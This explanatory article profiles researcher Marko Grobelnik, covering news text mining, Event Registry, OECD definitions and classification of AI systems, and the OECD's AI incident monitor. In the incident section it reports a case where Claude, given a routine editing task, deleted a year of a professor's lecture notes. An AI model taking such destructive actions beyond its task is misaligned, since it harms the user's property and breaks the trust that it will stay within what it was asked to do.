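# Marko Grobelnik: research at the Jožef Stefan Institute and work in AI policy

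## Who is Marko Grobelnik, and what has he researched?

Marko Grobelnik is a Slovenian researcher in artificial intelligence (AI). He co-leads the Artificial Intelligence Laboratory, also called the Department for Artificial Intelligence, at the Jožef Stefan Institute in Ljubljana. His field is text mining, the use of computers to find patterns, topics and facts in large collections of text. Much of the text he has worked with is news. He also works on AI policy. He has represented Slovenia on AI at the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD) and co-founded IRCAI, a research centre under the auspices of UNESCO. His laboratory is a technical partner of the OECD.AI Policy Observatory.

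The Jožef Stefan Institute began as a physics institute in 1949 and reports a staff of around 960, in fields from nuclear technology to environmental science. Grobelnik worked in the University of Ljubljana's computer science department in 1994 and 1995 before joining the Institute. His *Curriculum Vitae*, which the Italian research foundation FBK keeps online, has him there from 1 April 1996, while SICRIS's *Marko Grobelnik*, his entry in the national research register, gives 1 March 1997. The later date may be when he took a formal post. The register classes him as an "expert or technical associate" on half time, and he heads none of the 25 national projects it lists for him, but the CV describes him as managing a research group of 50 people. Much of that group's funding came from the EU. A biography from IJCAI (2009), a large AI conference, says he helped win and run EU projects that brought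 in about 8 million euros between 2000 and 2007. The Laboratory's formal head, according to the Jožef Stefan Institute's *Artificial Intelligence E3*, is Dunja Mladenić, his most frequent co-author.

Grobelnik is also chief executive of Quintelligence, a data-mining company that started in 2006 and whose clients include Bloomberg and Nasdaq, according to Event Registry, a news-analysis firm with roots in the Laboratory. The biography on the Jožef Stefan Institute's site lists him as general chair of the international conferences LREC 2016, on language resources and their evaluation, and The Web Conference 2021. In a September 2020 interview, *Artificial intelligence is first and foremost a big opportunity for Slovenia*, he told Kongres Magazine that The Web Conference would have brought 2,000 to 3,000 people to Slovenia in a normal year, but that the pandemic was pushing it online.

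### How a computer compares two texts

Mladenić and Grobelnik (2013), in *Automatic Text Analysis by Artificial Intelligence*, define text mining as the search for interesting regularities in large amounts of text, where interesting means "non-trivial, hidden, previously unknown and potentially useful". The text must first be converted into numbers. A common but crude method is to count how often each word in a vocabulary occurs in a document, ignoring the order of the words. Since every word in the vocabulary gets its own number, a document easily becomes a list of several tens of thousands of numbers, nearly all of them zero.

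Raw counts give too much importance to words like "the". So the program multiplies each count by a second factor, which is large for rare words and small for common ones:

weight = (times the word occurs in the document) × log(N / DF)

Here N is the number of documents in the collection and DF is the number of documents that contain the word. The name for this is TF-IDF, for "term frequency, inverse document frequency". Suppose a collection of 1,000 articles, and take logarithms to base 10. Three of the articles might come out like this, with the count first and the weight after the arrow:

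| Word | Articles with the word | log(N / DF) | Article A | Article B | Article C |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| the | 1,000 | 0 | 30 → 0 | 25 → 0 | 40 → 0 |
| earthquake | 10 | 2 | 2 → 4 | 1 → 2 | 0 → 0 |
| Chile | 100 | 1 | 1 → 1 | 2 → 2 | 1 → 1 |
| budget | 10 | 2 | 0 → 0 | 0 → 0 | 2 → 4 |

To compare two articles, the program multiplies their weights word by word, adds up the products, and divides by the product of the two lists' lengths (a list's length is the square root of the sum of its squared weights). The result, called the cosine similarity, is 0 when the articles share no weighted words and 1 when they use the same words in the same proportions. For A and B the sum is 4×2 + 1×2 = 10, the lengths are √17 and √8, and the similarity is about 0.86. For A and C it is 1/17, or about 0.06. All three articles contain the word "Chile", but only A and B appear to report the same earthquake.

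The method doesn't account for what words mean. It doesn't count an article about a "tremor" as similar to one about an "earthquake" on the basis of those words, and a Spanish article about a "terremoto" has almost no words in common with either.

### Early tools

Grobelnik's personal contribution is clearest in Text-Garden, a C++ library for sorting, clustering and visualizing documents and for collecting them from the web. The paper *Text-Garden* lists Grobelnik and Mladenić as the library's authors and credits five colleagues, including Blaž Fortuna, with components built on top of the core. Grobelnik and Mladenić recall that two people worked on it from 1996 until 2002, and that it became the group's main platform only in 2003, with about ten contributors.

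Two programs with graphical interfaces were built on top of it. Document Atlas draws a collection of documents as a map by extracting their main concepts and then placing each document on a plane, according to the Jožef Stefan Institute's *Description of DocumentAtlas*. OntoGen helps people build an ontology, which here means a set of topics and the relations between them. The user loads documents, the program proposes topics and names for them, and the user accepts, changes or rejects each proposal. OntoGen was meant for people who know a subject but have no training in ontology engineering. Fortuna is the first author of the main paper on each tool, including *OntoGen* (Fortuna, Grobelnik and Mladenić, 2007), so the tools seem to be largely his work, building on earlier work by Grobelnik and Mladenić.

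In 2004 Grobelnik and Mladenić also published a way to turn a news archive into a network, in which people, organisations and places are the nodes and a line joins any two that occur in the same article. One demonstration used 11,000 abstracts of technology news. The network showed who and what appeared together, but it did not represent events that many articles report.

### Event Registry

That notion is central to Event Registry, a system that collects news articles in many languages and groups them into events. Leban, Fortuna and colleagues (2014), in *Event Registry*, complain that people are interested in events but have to read articles, any of which may be partial or slanted. Gregor Leban is the first of the paper's four authors and Grobelnik the last. An earlier system, the European Commission's Europe Media Monitor, was already processing up to 100,000 articles a day in 2011, in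 twenty to fifty languages, as Steinberger (2011) reports in *A survey of methods to ease the development of highly multilingual text*. Steinberger explains that covering so many languages is useful because a local outbreak of malaria or a conflict between herders may never reach the English-language press.

First, a service called Newsfeed monitors the RSS feeds of news sites, which are machine-readable lists of new articles, and downloads the articles. In 2014 it covered around 75,000 sources and collected 100,000 to 200,000 articles a day, half of them in English. *News Across Languages* (Rupnik, Muhič and colleagues, 2015) gives a figure of about 100,000 outlets for 2015, but two different daily volumes, around 200,000 articles in one place and 430,000 in another.

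Next, software marks the names and key terms in each article and links them to Wikipedia pages. Many terms are ambiguous, so the software chooses a meaning based on how common each one is and the words around the term in the article. Because Wikipedia pages link to their counterparts in other languages, "plane" in an English article and "avión" in a Spanish one can get the same label.

Third, the program groups the articles in each language separately. It turns a new article into a weighted list, as in the example above, and compares it with the average list of every open group. In the 2015 version, the article joins the closest group if the similarity is above 0.4, and otherwise starts a new group. Articles A and B would form one group, and article C would start another because its similarity to their average is only about 0.1. The program stops comparing new articles with a group once the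 group's oldest article is more than four days old, since most events stay in the news only briefly.

When a group has enough articles (the number depends on the language), the system records it as an event and works out the basic facts:

- The title and summary come from the article closest to the centre of the group.
- The date is the one that the articles mention most often, if they mention it often enough. Otherwise the system takes the average publication date. Leban and colleagues preferred the average to the earliest date because a single old article in the wrong group would otherwise set the date for the whole event.
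- The place is the location with the most weight, and a location near the start of an article counts for more.
- The people and organisations are those that the articles name most often.

What remains is to notice that an English group and a Spanish group are about the same earthquake.

### Comparing articles across languages

Rupnik and colleagues decided against machine-translating everything into English first because they considered translation a harder problem than the one they had. They only needed to know whether two articles were about the same thing, but they had to check this billions of times a day and did not want to depend on a paid service. The work is credited to Jan Rupnik, Andrej Muhič, Gregor Leban, Primož Škraba, Blaž Fortuna and Grobelnik, in that order. The comparison method continues earlier papers by Rupnik, Muhič and Škraba alone.

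They used Wikipedia, where volunteers have linked pages on the same subject across languages. (Berlin had a page in 222 languages at the time.) An English page on earthquakes and its Spanish counterpart will each use many of their own language's earthquake words, even though neither is a translation of the other. A statistical technique called canonical correlation analysis uses this pattern to find weights for English words and Spanish words such that the two weighted sums rise and fall together across the linked pages. Each pair of sums behaves like a topic that the two languages share. With 500 topics, any article in either language becomes a list of 500 numbers, so cosine similarity can compare articles across the two languages.

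The trouble is that many languages share few pages or none. In the training data there was not one page in both Hindi and Piedmontese, a language of north-western Italy. There were, however, about 14,400 pages in both Hindi and English and 16,600 in both Piedmontese and English. English can thus serve as a hub: the program learns how each language relates to English, and gets the relation between Hindi and Piedmontese as a by-product. In symbols, with English as language 1, the method first compresses the data for each language i into a smaller table Yᵢ and then chooses weights wᵢ to maximise

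ρ(w₁ᵀY₁, w₂ᵀY₂)² + ρ(w₁ᵀY₁, w₃ᵀY₃)² + …

where ρ is the correlation between two weighted sums. Every term contains English. Leaving out the other pairs avoids estimates from a handful of shared pages, and it also turns a very hard optimisation into a standard eigenvector problem.

To test this, Rupnik and colleagues took a page in one language, ranked the pages of another by similarity, and noted where the true counterpart landed. They scored the results on a scale where 0 is no better than chance and 100 is perfect. With 500 topics, English and Spanish scored 97 or 98, depending on the direction. Hindi and Piedmontese scored 85 and 87 even though they shared no training pages, because the hub made up for the missing link between them. Haitian Creole and Waray-Waray, a language of the Philippines, scored only 16 and 28, because a hub can't make up for bad text. Most of the Creole pages were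 near-copies of a few templates, and the researchers estimated that at most 22% were useful for training.

The program also joins groups of news articles about the same event across languages, in two stages. For each article in a group, it finds the ten most similar articles in every other language, and the groups that contain those articles become candidates. A trained classifier then predicts whether each candidate covers the same event, using the article links, the overlap in Wikipedia concepts, and other features such as the place and the gap in time. For the test, two people labelled 808 pairs of groups in English, German and Spanish. Of these, 402 were matches and 406 were not, so random guessing would be right about half the time.

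With all the information, the classifier was right on 89.2% of the pairs. Wikipedia concepts alone gave 88.5% and the article links alone 78.3%. Adding the links to the concepts gave 89.4%, a gain well within the margin of error, so the mathematics behind the links contributed little to the final decision. It was more useful earlier, for cutting tens of thousands of possible groups down to a few candidates, and for handling articles that the system had not annotated, since annotation was too slow to run on everything. The hub method did not clearly beat an older technique, latent semantic indexing, at this task. With 500 topics, the hub method reached 78.2% and latent semantic indexing 78.9%. Rupnik and colleagues chose the hub method because it was more precise on small groups.

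Small groups were harder to match. When the two groups together had fewer than 20 articles, a classifier using only the hub method's links found 57.5% of the true matches, compared with 91.3% for larger groups. All these figures may somewhat overstate the system's performance, because the 808 pairs came from its own list of candidates, so the test did not count matches that the first stage had missed.

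### From research system to company

Event Registry has since become a company, with Leban as chief executive. Leban's undated slides, *Event Registry*, describe it as a spin-off of the Laboratory that started in 2017 with funding from Google, and give figures of 35 languages and about half a million articles a day. In March 2026 the company announced that it had registered as a research organisation (Kappus, 2026, *From Signals to Decisions*). In August 2026 its website, *Use the power of AI to turn news content into actionable insights*, claimed over 150,000 sources in more than 60 languages. The 2015 accuracy tests covered a much smaller system, so its present accuracy may be quite different.

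Researchers at the Laboratory still use it as a source of data. For *Political and Economic Patterns in COVID-19 News* (2022), Sittar, Major and three colleagues, with Mladenić and Grobelnik listed last, took from it 24,000 English-language articles on the pandemic, published by ten newspapers in nine countries between January 2020 and May 2021. They extracted the main topics by computer and scored the tone of each article. Newspapers in poorer countries wrote more about the cost of vaccines and money sent home by migrants, while those in rich countries wrote more about doses and quarantine. Left-wing newspapers raised questions about how well vaccines worked, and right-wing ones covered protests against lockdowns. The tone was mostly negative in the first four months, then improved in Europe and North America but was more mixed in Asia.

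These findings are hard to rely on because ten newspapers are very few to divide by both politics and national income, and the United States had only one newspaper, with about 5% of the articles. The sample was small partly because Event Registry did not have enough articles from many newspapers for every month, so the team had to leave them out. The tone scores are even less reliable. The software scores an article largely by looking up its words in a list, and "positive" and "tested" are among the most common words in several newspapers' later coverage, so it may have scored reports of positive tests as good news. The study is also inconsistent about Europe. One passage describes the tone there as mostly positive from May 2020 on, while another describes it as still negative between January and May 2021.

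### What such a system cannot do

The database contains only what news outlets publish. Event Registry's *What are events?* defines an event as something that several outlets report, on the assumption that more than one will cover anything significant. The database therefore leaves out anything that no journalist hears of and any story that only one local paper carries.

Event Registry's coverage also depends on which outlets it follows. In the one independent comparison, *Two Tales of the World*, Kwak and An (2016) compared it with GDELT, a larger American news database, over ten days of 2015. Event Registry had articles from 20,754 websites and GDELT from 63,268, with only 13,867 in common. Event Registry lacked 40% of the most productive tenth of GDELT's websites. The sample implies roughly 150,000 Event Registry articles a day, below both figures its developers gave that year. The most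 productive tenth of Event Registry's websites supplied 77.5% of its articles, and how much a site published was almost unrelated to how many people visited it. A raw count of articles may therefore reflect how much a few busy websites publish more than the importance of a story. However, the countries that got the most coverage were largely the same in both databases (a correlation of 0.87).

Mistakes in grouping also distort any later count of events. Suppose 100 real events are each covered by one English and one Spanish group of articles. Rupnik and colleagues' classifier found about 90% of matches when it used all their information. At that rate, ten events would be split in two, and the database would hold 110. At the rate for small groups, it would hold about 142. Wrong merges lower the count, but there is no reason to expect the two kinds of error to cancel. Anyone who counts events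 from the news has the same problem, including the OECD, whose AI incident monitor the Laboratory later helped to build.

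## What has he done in AI policy?

In AI policy, Grobelnik has represented Slovenia in international bodies, advised the OECD as an expert, and supplied it with data and software through the Laboratory. His main posts are these:

| Body or post | What it does | Does its output bind anyone? | His part |
|---|---|---|---|
| Digital Champion of Slovenia (2016) | Promotes digital skills at home and advises the European Commission | No | National appointee |
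| OECD working party on AI governance and its expert network | Writes guidance on applying the OECD's AI principles | No, though laws sometimes borrow from it | National representative and expert |
| Council of Europe's AI committees (CAHAI, then CAI) | Prepared and negotiated a treaty on AI and human rights | Yes, the states that ratify the treaty | National representative |
| GPAI | Brings governments and experts together on AI projects | No | National representative |
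| NATO's Data and Artificial Intelligence Review Board | Writes standards for the responsible use of AI in defence | NATO's own bodies, but not its member countries | National nominee |
| IRCAI (2020) | Does research on AI in Ljubljana, under the auspices of UNESCO | No | Co-founder |
| OECD.AI Policy Observatory | Publishes data and analysis on AI | No | Supplies technology through the Laboratory |

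According to the biography on the Jožef Stefan Institute's site, which the FBK CV largely repeats, he represents Slovenia at the OECD, the Council of Europe, NATO and GPAI. The biography gives his OECD post as "AIGO/ONEAI", which combines two different groups. OECD (2022) slides describe AIGO as a formal working party that the expert groups support. AIGO was also the name of an earlier expert group that prepared the OECD's 2019 principles. His best-documented work at the OECD is as an expert. His own biographies are the source for the NATO seat, since NATO explains only that each country nominates one person, who may come from government, academia, business or civil society.

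It is hard to tell which posts Grobelnik still holds, because his biographies change so little. An OECD event biography from 2024 has the same wording as one from 2022. The Slovenian government still described him as the country's "digital ambassador" in February 2021, in GOV.SI's *The COVID-19 pandemic has created a new reality*. He probably no longer represents Slovenia at the Council of Europe, because the country's delegates at the AI committee's meeting in November 2025 were two ministry officials, according to the Council of Europe's *List of Participants* (2025). It is unclear whether he still represents Slovenia at GPAI and the OECD. An undated profile, OECD's *Martin Marzidovsek*, lists another researcher from the Institute as Slovenia's representative in both, but a country can send more than one person. Grobelnik still gave IRCAI as an affiliation in January 2025.

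### The OECD principles

The OECD adopted its AI principles in 2019 as a Recommendation, which commits governments politically but is not law. Five of the ten principles concern AI itself: it should benefit people and the planet, respect human rights and fairness, be transparent, be robust and safe, and have someone accountable for it. The other five are recommendations to governments on research funding, data and computing power, regulation, jobs and skills, and international cooperation.

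In his slides for a talk in Oslo in January 2025, *OECD AI Policy Framework & Some Thoughts on AI*, Grobelnik calls the OECD AI principles "the only politically agreed AI document so far", with 44 countries supporting them. That was wrong by then, because UNESCO's 193 member states had adopted a Recommendation on the Ethics of AI in November 2021. The Council of Europe had also finished its treaty, which Digital Watch's *Committee on Artificial Intelligence (CAI)* described during the negotiations as the first binding international convention on AI and human rights. Its text was settled in March 2024 and ministers adopted it in May, as planned according to Digital Watch's *10th Meeting of Committee on Artificial Intelligence (CAI)*. The line on the slide may be left over from an older talk. *OECD Framework for the Classification of AI Systems* (OECD, 2022) makes the safer claim that the principles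 were the first AI standards governments pledged to build into their policies.

### What counts as an AI system

A law on AI needs a definition of it, and Russell, a computer scientist who co-wrote the field's standard textbook, argues that a shared one makes it easier for different countries' rules to work together. The OECD chose to define an "AI system" rather than AI itself, since a system is a more concrete thing to make rules about. Grobelnik's slides show the definition as a loop between a system and its surroundings. A bank's credit-scoring system, one of the OECD's own examples, has all the parts:

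- The environment is whatever the system observes and affects, here the applicants and their finances. It can change without the system doing anything, and the system usually sees only some of it. (Chess is an exception, because a program can see the whole board.)
- The input comes from the environment through machines or people. Here it includes payment records, application forms and rules that the bank's staff have written.
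- The model represents the environment. It might be a set of rules, or a formula that links income and past payments to the chance of repayment. People can read some models and not others.
- The objective appears twice in the diagram, each time with a measure of performance. When developers build the model, the objective might be to predict past repayments accurately. When the bank uses it, the objective might be to keep losses below a limit.
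- The output is a prediction, a recommendation or a decision, here a credit score. A machine or a bank employee acts on it by granting or refusing the loan, and so changes the environment.
- Autonomy is how far the system can learn or act without people. A bank that grants small loans automatically gives its system more autonomy than one where an employee signs off every loan.

Drawing the system as a loop makes some problems easier to see. For instance, an applicant the bank refuses has no chance to repay, so the bank's later repayment data come only from people it accepted.

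The OECD revised its definition of an AI system on 8 November 2023, partly to take account of generative AI, according to its *Recommendation of the Council on Artificial Intelligence*. The revision replaced the 2019 phrase "human-defined objectives" with "explicit or implicit objectives", because a language model can pick up objectives from its training text that its developers never wrote down and may not know about. It also added "content" to the list of outputs and described a system as one that "infers" from its input how to generate them.

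Another addition was "adaptiveness after deployment", meaning that some systems keep changing once they are in use, as when a speech recogniser adjusts to its owner's voice. This matters for regulation because a system that passes a safety test at launch may later change enough that the result no longer applies. The word "decisions" stayed in, although the expert group that Grobelnik co-chaired had left it out of its own 2022 version on the grounds that only humans make actual decisions.

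On his slides, Grobelnik lists the EU's AI Act, the G7, the US standards agency NIST and the Council of Europe as adopters of the 2023 version. The AI Act does use nearly the same words, which gives the previously non-binding definition legal force. The NIST entry is doubtful, at least for the agency's best-known document on AI, the AI Risk Management Framework. It came out in January 2023, before the revision, and adapts the 2019 wording. Grobelnik also lists the G20 and the European Commission as adopters of the 2019 version, but the G20's leaders welcomed only a set of principles drawn from the Recommendation that year.

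*Defining AI Models and AI Systems* (2026) links the shared definition of an AI system to Russell's textbook and the OECD's 2019 work, and finds that it has helped countries to agree but has also spread ambiguities. The term "AI model" is a particular problem because most definitions of it just refer back to AI systems. The OECD's own explanation, for example, describes a model as a core component of an AI system.

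### Where AI begins

Grobelnik appears to have written the 2024 OECD post *What is AI?* with Russell and Karine Perset, who has led the OECD's AI unit. The post considers what the definition excludes and argues that there is "no clear red line" between AI and other software, only a range of features that systems have to different degrees. Public opinion is no guide either, because most people no longer think of software that reads printed text as AI, even though it uses textbook AI methods.

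The post also distinguishes two sources of a system's apparent intelligence. In machine learning, much of it arises while the system is being built, as the program finds patterns that nobody gave it. In a hand-built system, part of it comes from the builders. Deep Blue's engineers gave the chess computer the rules of the game, but those only determined which moves were legal. It found good moves largely by working through what might happen next.

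Deep Blue is a fairly easy case. A harder one involves two banks that each score applicants with a spreadsheet, which gives points for income, years in a job and past payments. At the first bank, experienced loan officers chose the points. At the second, a statistical program worked them out from 10,000 old loans. By chance, the two sets of points are identical.

The second spreadsheet clearly fits the definition, because a program derived the model from data, which the OECD counts as inferring "how to generate outputs". The first is harder to classify. The OECD accepts hand-written rules as a possible basis for an AI system, and it also uses "inference" to mean getting an output from an input, which both spreadsheets do. On that reading the first is AI too, but so is almost any program with a rule in it. If inference has to involve more than adding up points, the first spreadsheet is not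 AI, and a law that used the definition would cover only the bank using the second, even though rejected applicants would see no difference between the two.

The post seems right that there is no sharp line, but this means that people applying the definition must often judge for themselves what counts as AI. The OECD acknowledges this, recommending extra criteria for particular uses and noting that a simple system can still be risky. For the two banks, it would make more sense to ask how the spreadsheet affects people than whether it is AI.

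### Classifying AI systems

The OECD's classification framework, published in February 2022, is a list of such questions. Grobelnik co-chaired the group behind it with Dewey Murdick of Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology and Jack Clark of the AI company Anthropic. More than 60 experts took part, including Mladenić. Perset led the drafting, and the three co-chairs helped research and write key sections.

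He also presented it in public, first as a draft with four dimensions. The final version has five. As he explained at the launch, according to OECD's *What do AI systems and cows have in common?*, "People & Planet" moved to the centre because most contributors to a public consultation in June 2021 wanted more explicit attention to people. The credit-scoring example, which is in both the framework and his slides, comes out like this:

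| Dimension | What it covers | Credit-scoring system |
|---|---|---|
| People & Planet | Users, the people affected, and their rights and well-being | The user is a bank employee with no AI training. Applicants cannot opt out, and the system may affect equal treatment and property rights. |
| Economic Context | Sector, purpose, scale and importance | A mature, widely used system in finance, run for profit. A breakdown would disrupt an essential service. |
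| Data & Input | Where the data come from and who owns them | Experts' rules, applicants' details and payment records. The data identify individuals. |
| AI Model | How developers build the model and how it changes | It learns from data, with some human rules added, and goes on changing in use. |
| Task & Output | What the system does and how independently | It forecasts repayment. Autonomy is low in the framework but medium on Grobelnik's slides. |

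The answers suggest what a regulator should look into, though they don't add up to a risk score. Applicants need some way to challenge a refusal because they can't opt out, and one test for discrimination before launch isn't enough because the model changes in use. The OECD meant the framework to lead to a method for assessing risk, which Grobelnik's 2025 slides still list as work in progress. The OECD also planned to use the framework in reporting AI incidents. In Britain, the medicines regulator and the health technology assessors at NICE were already adapting the framework to sort medical technologies for review.

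The two answers about the credit-scoring system's autonomy disagree, but both could be right for different banks. At the launch, Murdick said that autonomy is low if a person has to agree to each action and medium if a person can stop one. The system's autonomy is therefore low if an employee approves every loan and medium if the bank grants loans automatically while an employee watches.

The OECD found the same difficulty when it asked the public to classify sample systems. It received over 850 responses, 151 of them complete. People gave fairly consistent answers about who a system affects and what business it is in, but were less consistent on technical questions. Average agreement was only 56% on autonomy, which had three possible answers, but 85% on whether personal data identified anyone. Agreement was higher for specific applications, such as credit scoring, than for general ones,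 such as voice assistants.

The framework's classifications aren't always convincing. For example, it puts the credit-scoring system under "human language technologies", although the system works on structured data such as payments. A bigger weakness is that the framework doesn't suit general-purpose AI. In his slides, Grobelnik also classifies GPT-3, an early OpenAI language model, but warns that nearly every answer depends on what people use it for. That applies even more to today's models, which can do far more.

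### Following an innovation

Grobelnik's other main contribution at the OECD is technical. His team helped launch the OECD.AI Policy Observatory, which aims in part to spot important innovations early. The premise, as he puts it on the Oslo slides, is that the ideas that will affect people's lives in the next five to ten years have already been published.

In his account, an innovation typically starts in academic research. Publicly funded and open-source projects then take it up, developers discuss it, and someone patents it. Companies form around it and attract investment, which affects the job market. Universities add courses, the media report on it, things go wrong, and governments write policies. The Observatory has a source of data for each stage, among them:

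- OpenAlex and Scopus for academic papers, with about 200 million records
- GitHub for code, with about 30 million repositories
- Stack Overflow for discussions among programmers
- Preqin for investments, with more than 20,000 deals
- LinkedIn for the skills that workers have, and Adzuna for the jobs on offer
- Event Registry for news, with about a million articles a day.

The system tracks an innovation by searching each source for its name and plotting the results over time. Grobelnik's main example is TensorFlow, Google's free software library for machine learning. He describes a "cascading influence" that starts in the media and leads to projects, then academic papers, then patents, and then an effect on the job market. This differs from his general account, in which research comes first and the media come late. The difference makes sense because Google announced TensorFlow as a finished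 product.

But this order could easily arise without any series influencing another. If Google's announcement were the only cause of everything that followed, reporters would cover it the same week, and programmers would start using the library within a month. Researchers who tried it at once might take nine months to get a paper out. If a company filed a patent application in month three, the patent office would usually publish it around month 21, after the normal 18-month wait. Employers would start asking for TensorFlow skills when they next expanded their teams, perhaps after two years. The chart would then show news, projects, papers, patents and jobs, in exactly the order on the slide.

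His example of the LSTM, a type of neural network, shows another problem. In it, the sequence runs from informal forums to projects, academic papers, patents and jobs. But the LSTM comes from a 1997 academic paper, and Stack Overflow opened only in 2008, so the forums can't have started the process. The chart probably shows when the LSTM became popular in each place, which is useful to know, rather than where it came from.

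Direct links, such as patents that cite a paper or code that names the paper it implements, would be better evidence of influence. Predicting "the next big thing", another of the project's stated aims, would also require studying failures. His three examples, TensorFlow, the LSTM and knowledge graphs, all became widely used. Many other ideas must have had a burst of news coverage or a popular code repository and then faded, and without counting them no one can know how often an early rise leads to wide use.

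## How does the OECD's incident monitor work, and what has it found?

The OECD's AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor (AIM) is a public website that gathers news reports of harm, or possible harm, from AI. It had about 19,400 entries in late November 2026. AIM came out of an expert group that the OECD set up in January 2023 to define and track AI incidents. Grobelnik co-chaired the group with Irina Orssich of the European Commission, Elham Tabassi of the US standards agency NIST, and Mark Latonero, who was first at the White House and later at the US AI Safety Institute.

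The group started from existing standards, laws and other frameworks. The OECD's *Stocktaking for the development of an AI incident definition*, published in October 2023, compared how more than 30 of them deal with harm. The group's own definitions followed in May 2024.

### What counts as an incident

Perset and Aranda (2024), in *Defining AI incidents and related terms*, define an AI incident as "an event, circumstance or series of events" in which "the development, use or malfunction of one or more AI systems" leads, "directly or indirectly", to at least one of four harms. A serious incident involves a graver version of one of them:

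| Area | Incident | Serious incident |
|---|---|---|
| Health | "injury or harm to the health of a person or groups of people" | A death, or "serious harm" to people's health |
| Infrastructure | "disruption of the management and operation of critical infrastructure" | The same, if "serious and irreversible" |
| Rights | "violations of human rights", or a breach of legal obligations that protect "fundamental, labour and intellectual property rights" | A "serious violation" or "serious breach" of the same |
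| Property and surroundings | "harm to property, communities or the environment" | "serious harm" to any of these |

An AI hazard is an event, circumstance or series of events in which AI "could plausibly lead to" an incident, so near misses count as hazards. A serious hazard could plausibly lead to a serious incident or a disaster. A disaster is a serious incident that disrupts a whole community or society and may be more than it can cope with.

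The definitions are broad. Health includes mental health, and property includes money and a company's reputation. Deliberate misuse counts as an incident, and training a model on copyrighted text can count as one even before anyone has used the model.

The OECD's *From deepfake scams to biased AI* describes a man from Atlanta who spent ten days in jail after a facial recognition system wrongly matched him to a handbag theft in Louisiana. This is clearly an incident, because the use of an AI system led to a violation of his rights. It is less certain whether it is a serious incident, because Perset and Aranda leave each country to decide what "serious" means.

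An entry from November 2026 in the OECD's *AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor* is harder to classify. William Baude, a law professor in Chicago, gave Anthropic's Claude a routine editing task, and it deleted a year's worth of his lecture notes, which he later got back. AIM's software labelled this an incident because the files had been deleted, even though recovery was possible. But if nothing was lost in the end, it looks more like a near miss, and so a hazard. The classification depends on whether a temporary loss is "harm to property", and the definition sets no minimum level of harm. A simple count of incidents therefore gives this case the same weight as one in which someone spent ten days in jail.

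The group then worked on a standard form for reporting incidents. Perset, Aranda and Rispal (2025), in *Towards a common reporting framework for AI incidents*, collected 88 possible questions from four sources, including the classification framework whose development Grobelnik had co-chaired, and kept 29. Only seven are mandatory: a title, a description, how the AI system was involved, who is reporting, supporting material, the severity and the type of harm. The date, the country and the name of the AI system are optional. That makes the form quick to fill in, but may make it hard to tell whether two reports concern the same event. Countries can require more information, and they don't have to use the form.

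The same four people co-chaired the group during this work. The OECD has since combined its expert network with GPAI's. The group's current page, *AI Incidents*, lists no co-chairs, so it is unclear whether Grobelnik is still one.

### From news to database

The Laboratory's main account of the system is a paper in Slovene, *Pojavljanje incidentov ob uporabi Umetne Inteligence* ("The occurrence of incidents in the use of artificial intelligence"). Grobelnik, Besher Massri, Alenka Guček and Mladenić presented it at a conference in Ljubljana in October 2024. The version they described was fully automatic. It took news from Event Registry, which had already grouped articles into events, and analysed the headlines, summaries and opening paragraphs. Machine-learning models then picked out the incidents and hazards and sorted them by severity, industry, type of harm and who was affected.

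In November 2024 the OECD switched to large language models. The OECD's *Overview and methodology of the AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor* gives these steps:

1. AIM retrieves events that Event Registry has tagged with concepts such as "machine learning", "self-driving car" or "facial recognition". There are about 1,000 a day.
2. A small, cheap model (GPT-4o mini) reads the summary of each event and throws out those that seem irrelevant. A larger one (GPT-4o) sorts the rest into incidents, hazards and unrelated events.
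3. The models then classify each article in the event separately, and the most common label wins. If the summary suggested an incident but two of three articles describe only a hazard, the event becomes a hazard. If no article describes either, AIM drops the event.
4. Another model (o3-mini) writes a title and summary and fills in details such as the country and the type of harm. It works from three articles by different outlets, chosen by how highly each outlet ranks in its own country.
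5. AIM uses cosine similarity to find the ten entries already in the database whose summaries are closest to the new one. The model decides whether the new event belongs with any of them. If not, it becomes a new entry.

AIM runs this every day on events from the previous one to four days. The OECD warns that AIM will probably treat articles published later as a separate event. The method has changed since the OECD wrote the note. The explanations AIM now publishes with its entries refer to additional categories, such as "Beneficial Use".

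### The first results

By the end of August 2024, the older version had found 12,883 incidents and hazards in 70,612 articles, an average of about 5.5 articles each. The busiest month was February 2024. A search for generative AI returned 2,302 entries, about 18% of the total. Grobelnik and colleagues cite an analysis by Richard Benjamins in which 96% of incidents involved no physical danger, though the psychological and financial harm could be severe.

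Some of their examples are odd. One generative AI entry was about Apple developing an "AI personality" to replace its assistant Siri, which is a product plan rather than a harm. A search for Slovenia returned two entries, one of them about Microsoft's rising carbon emissions. It came up because an article mentioned that Microsoft used more electricity than Slovenia. In that version, at least, a country's entries did not necessarily describe events that happened there.

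These totals are inconsistent with today's. On 10 November 2026 AIM had about 18,900 entries, only about 6,000 more than in August 2024. But Mathias Cormann, the OECD's Secretary-General, gave an average of 324 a month for 2025 in Digital Watch's *Keynote by Mathias Cormann OECD Secretary-General India AI Impact*, and at that rate 2025 alone would account for almost 3,900 of those 6,000. The OECD has been reclassifying its older entries with the new method, and the most likely explanation is that it has removed many of them.

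### More incidents, or more news?

According to Cormann, the number of reports rose from 92 a month in 2022 to 324 a month in 2025, about three and a half times as many. The rate seems to have kept rising. AIM's total grew by about 500 in some 17 days of November 2026, or roughly 30 a day, compared with 11 a day in 2025. This increase may explain why the OECD's method note gives the daily number of new entries as "around 10" in one place and 30 in another.

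However, the amount of news about AI has also grown a lot. In January 2026, AIM's developers told AAAI, a large AI conference, that the number of incidents was rising but was stable as a share of all AI events in the news. By November 2026, the OECD had written on AIM's front page that incidents had "actually gone down as a share of all AI news".

Both statements appear to use the same denominator, since the chart on AIM's page shows incidents as a percentage of all AI events, but they cover different periods. The talk can't have covered much after 2025, so the rate may have been stable until then and fallen in 2026. The difference could also come from the starting year of the comparison or from the reclassified entries. If the number of incidents has nearly tripled since 2025 and their share has still fallen, the number of AI events in the news must have grown even faster.

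Neither figure measures how risky AI is to use. The following numbers are invented:

| | Year 1 | Year 2 |
|---|---|---|
| AI events in the news | 10,000 | 100,000 |
| Incidents among them | 200 | 2,000 |
| Incidents as a share of AI events | 2% | 2% |
| Incidents per billion uses, if use grows from 1 billion to 50 billion | 200 | 40 |
| Incidents per billion uses, if use grows from 1 billion to 2 billion | 200 | 1,000 |

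The count rises tenfold while the share stays flat, but the risk per use could have fallen to a fifth or risen fivefold. The share also depends on stories unrelated to safety. If newspapers print twice as many articles about AI companies' stock prices, the share of incidents falls even though nobody is safer.

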